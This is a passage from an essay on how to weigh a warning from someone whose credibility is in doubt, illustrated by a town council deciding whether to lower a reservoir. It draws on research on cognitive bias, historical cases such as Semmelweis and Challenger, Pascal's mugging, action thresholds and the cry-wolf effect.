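- *Problems in measuring the JTC-bias in patients with psychotic disorders* used a version of the task with fish. It found hasty decisions in 53% of 300 patients and 41% of 51 healthy people, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Hastier patients were no more convinced of their delusions.
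- So and Kwok (2015), in *Jumping to Conclusions Style along the Continuum of Delusions*, found that 28 patients with delusions decided sooner than people who were not patients. But 35 people who were prone to delusional ideas without being patients were no hastier than 32 who were not prone to them.

Some of the difference may come from how researchers ran the tests. *The Effect of Situational Experiment Conditions on Hasty Decision Making* notes that only 3 of the 35 studies in one meta-analysis clearly reported their test conditions, so patients and healthy people may not have done the task in comparable settings. Taylor, Hutton and Dudley (2014), in *Rationale and protocol for a systematic review and meta-analysis*, noted that older reviews had not systematically assessed the quality of the studies they pooled.

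Even if the link is real, many patients take their time, and hasty decisions are common among healthy people too. A councillor who wants to know whether the engineer decided too soon can ask how many readings she took first.

### Depressive realism

Someone might defend a gloomy warner by citing *depressive realism*, the idea that depressed people see the world more accurately than others. It comes from a 1979 experiment in which students judged how much control pressing a button gave them over a green light. Depressed students were better at recognising that they had none.

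The evidence for this claim has weakened since then. *Moderately more than you wanted to know*, a LessWrong review of earlier attempts to repeat the finding, found mixed results. In one analysis, the effect was smaller in more lifelike studies. Neuroscience News' *New Study Undermines the Theory That Depressed People Are Just More Realistic* describes a larger test from 2022, with about 250 online participants and 134 students. In each of 40 rounds, participants chose whether to press a button and then saw whether a light came on. The button affected the light for some participants but not for others.

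Online participants with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control, the opposite of the 1979 result. The researchers suspected that anxiety might explain this. Among the students, depression made little difference. InsideHook's *Sadly, Depression Might Not Make You More Realistic* says it is debatable whether the study was a direct replication, and the researchers had changed some of the measurements. But if depression made people more realistic, better measurements should have made the effect easier to see.

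More recently, PsyPost's *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias* reported that people with many depressive symptoms tend to underestimate how likely good outcomes are. If the engineer is depressed, the council has no grounds for treating her gloom as insight, and it has some reason to check whether she has overlooked good news about the dam.

### Distress that comes after the warning

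Giving a warning can itself make someone ill. Van der Velden, Pecoraro and colleagues surveyed 27 Dutch people who had reported wrongdoing outside their organisations (*Mental Health Problems Among Whistleblowers*, 2018). Of them, 44% had severe general mental health problems, compared with 7% of people matched for age, sex, education and household. About 81% said speaking up had affected their work very badly.

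The study also reports that 85% had severe anxiety, depression, distrust, sleeping problems or fear of public places. "Severe" here means a score that a fifth of the general population reaches on each scale, so many ordinary people would have a severe score on at least one of the five. Comparing the scales one by one is fairer. On four of the five, about half the whistleblowers had severe symptoms, against 20% of the population.

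van der Velden and colleagues found their participants through organisations that advise whistleblowers, which people who came through unharmed have less reason to contact. *The Negative Health Effects of External Whistleblowing* avoided some of this problem by using newspaper reports to find South Korean whistleblowers, 127 of whom completed the survey. Employers had dismissed 64% of them. Those who had lost their jobs reported somewhat more emotional and physical symptoms, with correlations of about 0.2. Lower income went with worse symptoms too, while people who had spoken up longer ago tended to have fewer.

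Retaliation would produce this pattern, but so could other causes. Employers might be quicker to dismiss people who are already unwell, and illness can reduce income. Neither study measured anyone's health before the warning, so they show that whistleblowers are often distressed but not when the distress began. *What Happens After Whistleblowing* (Edirisinghe, Vleugels and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 34 studies and found that most of this research surveys people only once.

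Distress can evidently make someone a target of bullying as well as result from it. *Mental Health Problems as a Risk Factor for Workplace Bullying* cites seven studies that followed more than 18,000 people in total, in which earlier mental health problems raised the odds of later being bullied by a factor of 1.74. If 10% of employees without earlier problems were bullied, about 16% of those with them would be.

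The council can work out the order of events in the engineer's case. If she first reported seepage in March and began sleeping badly in May, after the operator barred her from the site, poor sleep can't have caused the March report. It might still have affected the readings she took in June.

### One person's claim in her own field

Most of these studies tested people on tasks unlike their own work, such as judging strangers' stories or guessing which jar a bead came from, so most are weak evidence about an anxious engineer reading a kind of gauge she has used for twenty years. The measured effects are also small. If anxiety raised the engineer's odds of reporting a fault by as much as it raised the odds of calling a statement a lie in Lozano's study, her hit rate would rise from 80% to about 84% and her false-alarm rate from 10% to about 12.5%. The probability of a fault after her warning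 would then be 12% instead of 14%. A severe illness might have a much larger effect, but the council would need evidence about how it affects her work.

Impairment matters most when the warning depends on something that only the warner saw or heard. SMU's *Seeing you distorts my memory* describes three studies, each with at least 200 college students. People with high attachment anxiety were more prone to false memories of what they had watched someone say on video, and they remembered more accurately when they read or heard the same kind of information. If that holds outside the laboratory, an anxious engineer's account of a conversation with the operator may be less reliable than her summary of his written report.

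Suppose she says she heard the foundation grinding while she was alone in the inspection tunnel at three in the morning. The sound was faint, she had barely slept for a week, and nobody recorded it. Fear or exhaustion could have led her to mistake an ordinary noise for grinding, and an illness that causes hallucinations could have made her hear grinding when there was no sound. She could be so likely to make such a report when nothing is wrong that this one should raise the council's estimate of the danger only slightly. The council could leave a recorder in the tunnel for a few nights and have another engineer listen to the recording.

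## What the record of past warnings shows

While the recorder runs in the tunnel, one councillor is likely to bring up an expert whom everybody ignored until disaster struck, and another a panic over nothing. Both may remember correctly, but to learn anything from such cases, the council has to ask what listeners could have worked out at the time and how many similar warnings everyone has forgotten.

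### Ignaz Semmelweis and childbed fever

In the 1840s the Vienna General Hospital had two maternity clinics. Doctors and medical students worked in the first and midwives in the second, and the day a woman arrived determined which clinic admitted her. Ignaz Semmelweis, a Hungarian doctor, became an assistant in the first clinic in 1846. His book *The Etiology, Concept and Prophylaxis of Childbed Fever* (1861) records 1,989 deaths in 20,042 births (9.9%) at the first clinic from 1841 to 1846, and 691 in 17,791 (3.9%) at the second.

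In March 1847 Semmelweis learned that his colleague Jakob Kolletschka had died after a student's knife pricked his finger during an autopsy. Kolletschka's body showed the same damage as the bodies of women who had died of childbed fever. Semmelweis concluded that doctors' hands were carrying matter from corpses to patients. From mid-May he made everyone wash their hands in a chlorine solution before examining patients. In 1848, the first full year of washing, the death rate was 1.27% in the first clinic and 1.33% in the second.

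This was unusually good evidence for its time. In *The disservice of publishing preliminary results based on a premature hypothesis*, Lynøe, Juth and Eriksson (2025) call it an almost randomised trial, because the day of admission determined each woman's clinic, which made the two groups comparable. The hospital had also once swapped the two clinics' wards, and the deaths had followed the first clinic to its new rooms, so the building was not the cause.

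Most leading obstetricians still rejected Semmelweis's explanation. Kadar and Croft (2020), in *Why Semmelweis's doctrine was rejected*, translated an 1850 editorial from a Paris medical journal. Its writer, who had seen the 1848 figures, argued that the fall in deaths might have some other cause, since epidemics of childbed fever came and went. The objection was reasonable, because the monthly death rate had varied between 0.74% and 22.55% in 1841. But a chance fluctuation would have had to begin at about the same time as the handwashing and close a gap that had lasted six years. After Semmelweis left Vienna, the clinic grew careless about handwashing, and its death rate climbed to 9.1% in 1854.

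Lynøe and colleagues attribute much of the resistance to Semmelweis to early publicity. A friend announced his discovery in December 1847, after infections from a cancer patient had pushed the death rate back up. Early publicity can't be the whole explanation, because the Paris editor had the much better results for 1848 and was still unconvinced. Lynøe and colleagues also note that many doctors adopted the washing while rejecting the theory behind it, so Semmelweis was only partly rejected.

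Semmelweis did little to help his own case. In 1849 he declined an invitation to present his findings to the Vienna Medical Society, according to Ravel, Pandiyan and Chandran (2025), in *Ignaz Philipp Semmelweis (1818–1865)*. In open letters published in 1861 and 1862, he called his opponents murderers and one of them a "medical Nero", according to Schreiner (2020), in *Ignaz Semmelweis*. In 1865 his family and friends tricked him into entering an asylum, where he died of infected wounds two weeks later. Schreiner thinks exhaustion and diabetes explain his condition better than syphilis or early Alzheimer's disease, but nobody can be sure of a diagnosis so long after his death.

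Semmelweis collected his evidence in 1847 and 1848, and the Paris journal dismissed it in 1850. He wrote the abusive letters more than ten years later and entered the asylum later still. This order matters because the story is easily retold as one about a madman who happened to be right. His illness in 1865 can't have changed the number of deaths in 1848, and the letters can't have caused the first rejection, though they may have prolonged it. A doctor who read only the letters had reason to doubt what Semmelweis said about his opponents, but no reason to doubt the hospital's death records.

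### Roger Boisjoly and the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's sections. In July 1985 Boisjoly warned his managers in a memo that a joint failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order – loss of human life". The memo is reprinted in Letters of Note's *the result would be a catastrophe* (2009).

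The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) found that Leon Ray, a NASA engineer, had already called the joint design unacceptable in 1977, after a test showed the joint opening under pressure when it should have closed. When hot gas began to damage the rings on flights, NASA and Thiokol increased the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected the temperature at the launch site to fall as low as 18°F (−8°C) overnight. In a conference call that evening, Boisjoly and his colleagues advised NASA not to launch below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest flight so far. Thiokol's managers at first supported them, then changed their minds after a private discussion. The shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

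After a call with Thiokol on the afternoon before the Challenger launch, two NASA managers differed on whether they had heard a warning. Judson Lovingood thought Thiokol was recommending a delay, while Stanley Reinartz thought it was only raising questions. Reinartz decided not to tell the senior officials responsible for the launch. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have gone ahead if they had known all the facts.

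Boisjoly's listeners had some reason to think his false-alarm rate was low. He explained on the call why he had been comfortable flying at normal temperatures, so he didn't object to every launch. But he couldn't quantify the danger when managers asked him to.

The data to support him existed, but on the evening before the launch the participants compared only the flights with O-ring damage. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later printed two graphs of O-ring damage against temperature. The first shows only the flights with damage, and has no obvious pattern because some damage had occurred in warm weather. The second adds the undamaged flights. All four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones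 would be about 1 in 300.

### Two false warnings that people believed

Rafid Ahmed Alwan al-Janabi, an Iraqi chemical engineer known to American agencies as "Curveball", sought asylum in Germany in 1999. He told German intelligence that Iraq was making biological weapons in mobile laboratories. On 5 February 2003 Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, used his account at the United Nations to argue that Iraq was a serious threat. After the invasion the following month, investigators found no such laboratories. In 2011 Janabi told *The Guardian* that he had invented them to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

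Intelligence officers had doubted him before the war. In 2005, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported that British intelligence had told the CIA in 2002 that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, though the British were still inclined to believe much of his story. Later in 2002, a German official warned a CIA division chief that the story might be made up. Satellite photographs showed a wall across the route he said the lorries took into one site.

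The informant's character mattered in this case because the warning depended almost entirely on his word. The commission found that nearly all the information about mobile laboratories came from Curveball. American analysts thought that other informants had confirmed his account, but the Defense Intelligence Agency had already identified one of them as a fabricator.

Iben Browning, a business consultant with a doctorate in zoology, predicted that tidal forces would create a 50% chance of a major earthquake around New Madrid, Missouri, within two days of 3 December 1990. Enormous earthquakes had struck the area in 1811 and 1812. In October, a panel of earthquake scientists rejected the prediction and found that Browning's earlier forecasts had done no better than guesswork. But the director of a university earthquake centre had vouched for him, and newspapers repeated his claim to have foreseen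 the 1989 San Francisco earthquake. Schools in several states closed, but the predicted earthquake did not happen.

The US Geological Survey now gives the New Madrid area a 25–40% chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more in any 50 years. That is about 1 in 10,000 for any given five-day period. To raise that chance to 50%, Browning's prediction would have needed a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, and nothing in his record suggested one close to that.

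Browning had given an even chance that nothing would happen, so the quiet week was only weak evidence against him. The panel's criticism of his method and record was much stronger evidence, and it was available to the public six weeks before the predicted date.

### Precautions against harms that never came

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA combined from different organisms. They feared that bacteria carrying, for example, genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and infect people. In February 1975 about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, and the feared epidemic never happened.

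The pause probably didn't prevent an epidemic. In 1979 researchers put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into laboratory bacteria and exposed mice to them. The bacteria proved far less infectious than the virus. Laboratories then carried out vast numbers of experiments under looser rules, without the harm we would expect if strict containment had been holding back an epidemic. But the warning Berg and his colleagues gave in 1974 was accurate, because they said only that the experiments might be dangerous and that scientists should find out first.

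In early 1976 a new strain of swine influenza infected soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, and killed one of them. Health officials feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and in March President Gerald Ford announced a plan to vaccinate the whole country. Vaccinations began in October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The government stopped the vaccinations in December because the vaccine appeared to cause Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse or kill. The vaccine caused roughly one extra case of the syndrome for every 100,000 people vaccinated.

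The vaccine wasn't the reason there was no pandemic. The strain had caused no outbreak outside Fort Dix in the eight months before vaccinations began, and about four in five Americans were never vaccinated. The warning was reasonable in March, when officials couldn't have known that the strain wouldn't spread, but by autumn they had several months of reassuring evidence.

Sometimes it helps to look at people who took fewer precautions. Before 2000, companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars correcting computers that stored years as two digits, and few serious failures followed. Critics pointed out that countries such as Italy had done much less and also had few failures. Defenders replied that those countries relied less on computers and used software that others had already corrected. Both points are plausible, so the spending probably prevented some failures but was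 partly unnecessary.

### Why a list of cases can't give a success rate

These cases, like those of Markopolos, Stalin and Wakefield, are well known because something remarkable happened, so they can't show how often warnings prove right.

Suppose people give 1,000 warnings and 20 are true. After a disaster, journalists and investigators search for anyone who warned of it, so 15 of the true warnings become famous. Only the ten most spectacular of the 980 false warnings do. Someone who studied all 25 famous warnings would conclude that 60% of warnings are true, when the real figure is 2%, while someone who studied only the famous false warnings would conclude that none are.

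It is also hard to show that a heeded warning was right, because heeding it may prevent the disaster. If NASA had waited for warmer weather, Challenger might well have flown safely. Boisjoly would then have seemed to have delayed a launch for no reason, and nobody would list him among the people whose warnings were right.

Hindsight also makes the true warnings look more obvious than they were. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave students a description of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely various outcomes had been. Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory about a 34% chance. Those who were told that the British had won, but were asked to judge from the description alone, gave it about 57%. Students falsely told that the Gurkhas had won also thought that outcome more likely than the uninformed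 students did.

Roberta Wohlstetter described the same problem in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), her history of the Japanese attack of December 1941. American officials had many signs that an attack was coming, but they also had a mass of information that pointed to other targets or to nothing. After the attack, historians could pick out the reports that mattered. Someone who reads Boisjoly's memo today has the same advantage over NASA's managers, who were also responsible for hundreds of other parts whose failure could destroy the shuttle.

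### Counts that include the failures

Calculating a success rate for warnings requires a complete set of them, or at least a set that wasn't selected by how the warnings turned out. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner partly met this requirement in a chapter of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a European Environment Agency report. They examined 88 cases that critics of regulation had called false alarms, meaning that a government had acted against a danger that didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner agreed in only four cases: the swine flu programme, saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight, a maize disease. In many of the others, the danger was real or scientists were still arguing about it. In some, governments had never regulated the supposed danger.

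Hansen and Tickner started from the critics' complaints instead of from all warnings, and their definition of a false alarm excluded any alarm that everybody sensibly ignored. Their count of 4 false alarms in 88 cases, about 5%, therefore doesn't show how often warnings in general are false. They also favour precaution, and a less sympathetic reader might classify some of the unsettled cases differently. Their review does show that people who compile lists of false alarms often fail to check them.

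Company hotlines come closer to a complete count of warnings, because their operators record every report before anyone knows whether it is true. NAVEX sells hotline services to thousands of employers and publishes yearly figures. In those from the early 2020s, the typical employer confirmed a little over 40% of the reports it investigated. Employers confirmed about half of the reports from people who gave their names and somewhat more than a third of anonymous reports.

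A listener should therefore give an anonymous report somewhat less weight, but ignoring all such reports would mean discarding many true ones. The gap may also exaggerate the difference in accuracy, since investigators often can't ask an anonymous person for details and may have to close the case without learning whether the report is true. Companies also aren't impartial when they judge complaints about themselves, so an unconfirmed report isn't necessarily false.

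The council can't use these figures to work out how often engineers are right about dams. Most hotline reports concern fairly common events that have already happened, such as harassment or theft. Serious foundation faults are much rarer, which is why the council's estimate after the engineer's warning was only 14%.

### Clarke and Eddy's Cassandra coefficient

Richard Clarke was the White House's counter-terrorism chief and had warned about al-Qaeda before the attacks of 11 September 2001. In *Warnings* (2017), he and R. P. Eddy, another former national security official, studied experts whom officials had ignored before disasters such as Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident. They turned what these cases had in common into a checklist, which they call the "Cassandra coefficient". In a talk for Big Think, Clarke described its four headings:

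- **The warner.** Cassandras are recognised experts who rely on data, feel personally responsible for raising the alarm, and have typically never predicted a disaster before.
- **The decision-maker.** Often nobody is clearly in charge, or the person in charge has other plans or can't follow the technical argument.
- **The issue.** People resist a warning if the danger is complex, has never occurred before or would require enormous changes.
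- **The critics.** Some critics identify errors in the warner's data. Others dismiss the warning without doing so, and some have been paid to.

In The Penn Gazette's *Cultivating Cassandras*, Clarke says that these common features should let people distinguish in advance between an expert who is likely to be right and a baseless scaremonger. But the features listed under the decision-maker and the issue mostly explain why people ignore a warning. A false warning of an unprecedented disaster would meet the same resistance as a true one.

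The other two headings are more useful. According to MIT News' *Why we should welcome warnings*, Clarke found that Cassandras repeatedly gave their data to other experts and challenged them to prove it wrong. A council can check whether a warner does this and whether those experts find a mistake. But requiring recognised expertise would have counted against Semmelweis, who started at the clinic as a 28-year-old assistant. It would also have counted against Browning, correctly, and in favour of Berg and his colleagues, who feared an epidemic that never came.

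Clarke also says that all the Cassandras he and Eddy knew of had been criticized in similar ways, such as being called obsessive. But people who give false warnings may be criticized this way just as often. To find out, Clarke and Eddy would have to examine false warnings as closely as true ones, and they give false ones only a little attention in their book.

Peter McCluskey, a professional investor, makes a similar objection in a review on his blog, Bayesian Investor. One of the book's heroes is an analyst who foresaw the near-collapse of the bank Citigroup in 2008. McCluskey says that thousands of people with similar skills warn that something is wrong with one company or another. He ignores most of these warnings because he sees too little difference between those that prove right and those that prove wrong. A reader of Clarke's article similarly pointed out that someone could start a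 blog for every major city, predict a severe economic downturn in each, and be right about a few.

McCluskey also tried the checklist on the warnings about Madoff. The warner scored high, the decision-makers moderate, and the issue and the critics low, so he would have given these true warnings a fairly low priority. When he began to apply it to other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda and the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water, he answered "maybe" to each. He expects Clarke and Eddy would score some items differently, and a checklist is hard to rely on if informed readers score it differently.

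A fair test would need many new warnings. Several people would score each one independently before anyone knew the outcome, and researchers would later compare the scores with what happened. Clarke and Eddy apply their method to current warnings, such as those about asteroids and gene editing, but nobody seems to have published a test of this kind.

Clarke has made one forecast that people can check. At the MIT event he said the sea could rise by 6 to 9 metres by 2050 or 2075. Even 6 metres by 2075 would have required an average of about 10 centimetres a year from when he spoke, more than 20 times the recent rate. He said only that this could happen, so a smaller rise wouldn't strictly prove him wrong, but people can already check whether the rate is increasing nearly fast enough to reach 6 metres.

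### The argument from failed doomsdays

A councillor might reject all such checklists, arguing that people have always predicted disaster and the world is still here. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) makes a careful version of this argument. It lists popular fears that nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming would destroy civilisation, and notes that civilisation has survived. It suggests that society has a demand for such predictions whether or not they are true, but accepts that each has its own reasoning and needs to be assessed separately.

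If many similar predictions have failed, a listener should give the next one a lower prior probability. The difficulty is choosing the *reference class*, the group of past cases to compare it with. A sceptic can choose predictions that technology would end civilisation, all of which have failed so far, while a believer can choose specialists' warnings about a hazard in their own field, which include true ones about asbestos, leaded petrol and the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. Both can pick the class after deciding what answer they want. The council's 2% came from inspections of dams of the same age and build, a class that anyone could have chosen before the engineer spoke.

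The list of failed warnings is also shorter than people assume. Early fears of trains and electricity were about narrower dangers than the end of the world, which people are often said to have expected. Some Victorian doctors wrongly feared that railway travel could drive passengers mad. New Yorkers had good reason to demand in 1889 that companies bury their overhead cables, because a lineman had just been electrocuted in front of a crowd. Palladium dates the first popular fear that civilisation would end to the years after the First World War, when many writers expected new weapons to destroy it. Those who predicted that air forces would bomb cities indiscriminately were right, although they overestimated the effects.

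Other predictions really did fail. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but famines that decade killed far fewer. That error is a fair reason to trust Ehrlich's later forecasts less and to be wary of other forecasts that rely on the same reasoning. It is a much weaker reason to distrust someone who warns of a different danger on different evidence.

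Nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of human extinction, so the record can contain only wrong ones. The operator could make a similar argument about the dam. Everyone who has said it was about to break has been wrong, but that is true of any dam still standing, including one that will break tomorrow. Tegmark and Bostrom found that the safety analysis of the Brookhaven collider made the same mistake of treating past survival as evidence of safety. Ehrlich doesn't have this excuse, because billions of people would have survived the famines he predicted and could have reported that he was right.

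Humans could not have observed their own extinction, and philosophers disagree about how far this undermines the evidence of survival. In a story by John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of expert marksmen, and they all miss. He couldn't have observed his own death, but he would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. By the same reasoning, humanity's survival may be some evidence that earlier dangers were small.

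Suppose people have given 20 separate warnings of extinction. If each had a 10% chance of coming true, humanity had only about a 12% chance of surviving them all. On Leslie's view, survival is good evidence that the risks were generally lower than 10%. If each had a 1% chance, humanity had about an 82% chance of surviving all 20, so a listener should expect that none would have come true even if every warning stated the risk accurately.

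## Deciding what to do before credibility is settled

Studying a warner's motives, health and record usually leaves the listener well short of certainty. The surveyor's warning, for example, raised the estimated probability of danger from 1% to 10%. The council still has to decide whether to act on that estimate or wait.

### The action threshold

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L, and the danger has probability p. Taking the precaution costs C whatever happens. Doing nothing costs L if the danger is real and nothing if it isn't, which averages pL. The precaution is therefore the cheaper choice when pL is greater than C, or

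p > C / L

The *action threshold* is the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it would prevent. If the precaution costs 2 and the loss would be 100, the threshold is 2%. If the surveyor's warning has a 10% chance of being right, ignoring it costs the council 10 on average and acting on it costs 2, so the council should act even though she is probably wrong.

A listener who acted only on warnings exactly at the 2% threshold would take 49 needless precautions for every useful one, and would still break even. Katja Grace similarly writes on her blog, World Spirit Sock Puppet, that if losing a flock to wolves is a hundred times worse than responding to a false alarm, stopping one attack is worth responding to up to 99 false alarms.

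The formula needs the probability of the loss, which here is a flood. After the engineer's warning, the probability of a fault is 14%, and she gave a faulty dam a one-in-ten chance of breaking this winter, so the probability of a flood is about 1.4%. If lowering the water costs 2 and the loss from a flood is 100, that is just below the 2% threshold. If the council expects a flood to kill people and therefore puts the loss at 1,000, the threshold drops to 0.2% and the council should lower the water. Two councillors who trust the engineer equally can still vote differently because they value the loss differently, and questioning her further won't settle that.

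The formula also assumes that the precaution prevents the whole loss. If lowering the water would prevent only half of the expected loss, the threshold doubles to 4%. Any harm the precaution does, such as the cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome after the 1976 swine flu vaccinations, belongs in C. The formula works with averages, so a town that could never recover from a flood needs a larger L to account for that.

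### Checking first

The council often has a third option: paying someone to check whether the danger is real. Suppose the check costs 0.1, is always accurate and gives its result in time. The council then takes the precaution only if the danger is real, so with a 10% chance of danger the expected cost is 0.1 + (10% × 2), or 0.3. That is far less than the 2 it would cost to believe the surveyor or the 10 to dismiss her.

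| Probability of the danger | Average cost of ignoring it | Cost of acting at once | Average cost of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.05%** | 0.05 | 2 | 0.10 |
| **1%** | 1 | 2 | 0.12 |
| **10%** | 10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| **50%** | 50 | 2 | 1.10 |
| **98%** | 98 | 2 | 2.06 |

With these costs, checking is the best choice at any probability between about 0.1% and 95%. Two councillors who put the danger at 1% and 50% disagree about the surveyor, but both should vote for the check. The SEC's staff could likewise have agreed to check Markopolos's warning even if they disagreed about him, since a call to the share depository would have cost almost nothing.

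Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose this one detects 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. If it finds nothing, the probability of danger falls from 10% to 1.2%, which is below the threshold, so the council can skip the precaution. The average cost of checking, including losses from missed dangers, is then about 1.5, which is still less than 2. But if the check detects only 80% of real dangers, a clear result leaves the probability at 2.4%, above the threshold. The council should then take the precaution whatever the result, so the check would be a waste of money.

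A slow check has a different drawback, which is that the harm may come before the result. If the check is otherwise perfect, acting at once is better than waiting when a real danger has more than about a 17% chance of striking before the result arrives. The council may be able to do both, by lowering the water now and refilling the reservoir if the result is reassuring. If the precaution's cost builds up evenly over the winter and the check takes a tenth of the winter, this costs about 0.5 on average and keeps the town protected throughout. It works only for reversible precautions, so it makes sense to look for one first.

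Sometimes a full check is not possible. Nobody can inspect the dam's foundation before summer, so the council has to compare its best estimate of the probability with the threshold. A partial check, such as having another engineer read the gauges, is still useful if the result could move that estimate across the threshold.

### Pascal's mugging

The threshold C/L falls as the claimed loss rises, so an alarmist can seemingly justify any precaution by claiming a large enough loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and wrote that he had no satisfactory solution.

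Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned the problem into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the chance that the mugger has magic powers and will keep his promise at one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is therefore 100 happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one. Pascal has committed himself to maximising expected value, so he hands over the wallet.

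One reply is that larger claims deserve less belief. Pascal says this early in the dialogue, when the mugger is still offering money. He allows a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting back ten times what is in his wallet, but thinks it much less likely that he would get 2,000 times as much. *Counting on numbers* (Baumann, 2009) points out that the mugger never objects to this reasoning. An honest warner is limited to the loss she has evidence for, while someone making up a story can pick whatever number gets him the wallet. A huge number without evidence is therefore more typical of invention.

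This reply works only if the listener's belief falls at least as fast as the claimed loss rises. If a claim of ten times the loss is only five times less likely, the mugger can still win by claiming a large enough loss. The reply can also lead a listener to start with so low a prior that they ignore a real catastrophe, however good the evidence becomes. It is safest when used against bare assertions, with gauge readings counted in the normal way.

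Comparing a warning with rival dangers also helps. Some philosophers argue that Pascal should consider other unlikely benefactors, who might reward him just as richly for keeping his wallet. For the same reason, Ord and colleagues were not worried about dropping a pencil. If a stranger tells a council that the world will end unless it empties the reservoir, the council can imagine an equally unsupported disaster caused by emptying it. The engineer's warning is different because her readings point to one danger and not to its opposite.

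A third reply is to limit in advance what one source can trigger. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* suggests that a firm policy of ignoring blackmail deals with a mugger who makes threats, but not with Bostrom's mugger, who offers a reward. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value, and the two discuss how far this would help him plan against future muggings. A council could decide that one person's unsupported word is enough for a check or a cheap, reversible precaution, and that anything more expensive needs evidence from someone else. Such a rule would sometimes delay a justified response, but without it, anyone who wanted the reservoir emptied would know what to say, and false alarms would become more common.

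Few real warnings need to be treated as Pascal's muggings. EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* argues that the case for working on certain large risks is not fundamentally different from everyday reasoning, such as the case for voting, which people don't consider a Pascal's mugging. People also wear seat belts on short trips where the chance of a fatal crash is below one in a million. A 1% danger is more than ten thousand times as likely as that, so calling a warning about it a Pascal's mugging misuses the term.

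### What false alarms do to later warnings

Acting on warnings that are probably false may make people stop listening. Carnation, a small town in Washington State, lies below a dam and has a siren to warn residents if the dam fails. After repeated false alarms, one resident told Nautilus she would wait to find out whether an alarm was real, although she thought waiting was probably a mistake.

In laboratory experiments described in *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz threatened volunteers with a painful electric shock, called it off, and then threatened them again. They showed weaker physical signs of fear the second time. These experiments are only indirect evidence about what people do, because someone who is less frightened by a siren can still move to safety.

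LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, measured the decisions of students playing managers who had to choose each night whether to salt the roads. Salting cost $1,000, and failing to salt before a freeze cost $5,000, so the action threshold was a 20% chance of a freeze. A computer aid recommended salting whenever the chance was at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%, depending on the group. The share of its recommendations that were unnecessary ranged from 68% at the lowest cutoff to 53% at the highest.

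Students who got the most false alarms trusted the aid less and made worse decisions. InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* quotes the researchers as calling this the first controlled evidence of a cry-wolf effect, though a moderate one, in weather decisions. Raising the aid's threshold from 20% to 30% removed some false alarms but made no significant difference to trust, obedience or the quality of decisions. Telling students the probability of a freeze along with the advice helped much more. At the 20% threshold, it cut the average expected cost of a night's decision from about $1,050 to $991, compared with $920 for perfect decisions.

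The first evidence from real disasters came from tornadoes. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Where the share of false warnings was one standard deviation higher, a tornado was expected to kill 12% to 29% more people and injure 14% to 32% more, other things being equal. Earlier warnings had an effect of about the same size, so they concluded that forecasters could not reduce casualties by accepting more false alarms to catch more tornadoes, or the reverse.

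Survey results are less consistent. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in 12 southeastern states. Close to 88% of tornado warnings in their counties had been false, but respondents guessed about 39%, and their guesses were unrelated to the actual rate in their county. The actual rate also did not predict whether they said they had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to say they had. Lim and colleagues acknowledge that this contradicts earlier work, including a national survey in which people took less action where false alarms were more common. One possible explanation is that people who often take shelter have more chances to notice that nothing happened.

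Three recent Japanese studies of flood warnings disagree as well:

- Kotani, Ogawa and Matsushima (2025), in *Does the performance of a flood early warning system affect casualties*, found that municipalities with more false alarms tended to suffer more casualties and economic losses in the 2018 floods.
- Matsuda, Kotani and Onishi (2025), in *Causal effects of perceived false alarm ratio on flood protective actions*, surveyed 419 residents after a tropical storm and found no significant effect of believing that false alarms were common.
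- Watanabe, Kotani and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional responses and perceptions of false alarms in flood warnings*, surveyed 997 residents of another region and found that people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate. The effect was weaker among those who felt pleased or relieved when a flood didn't come.

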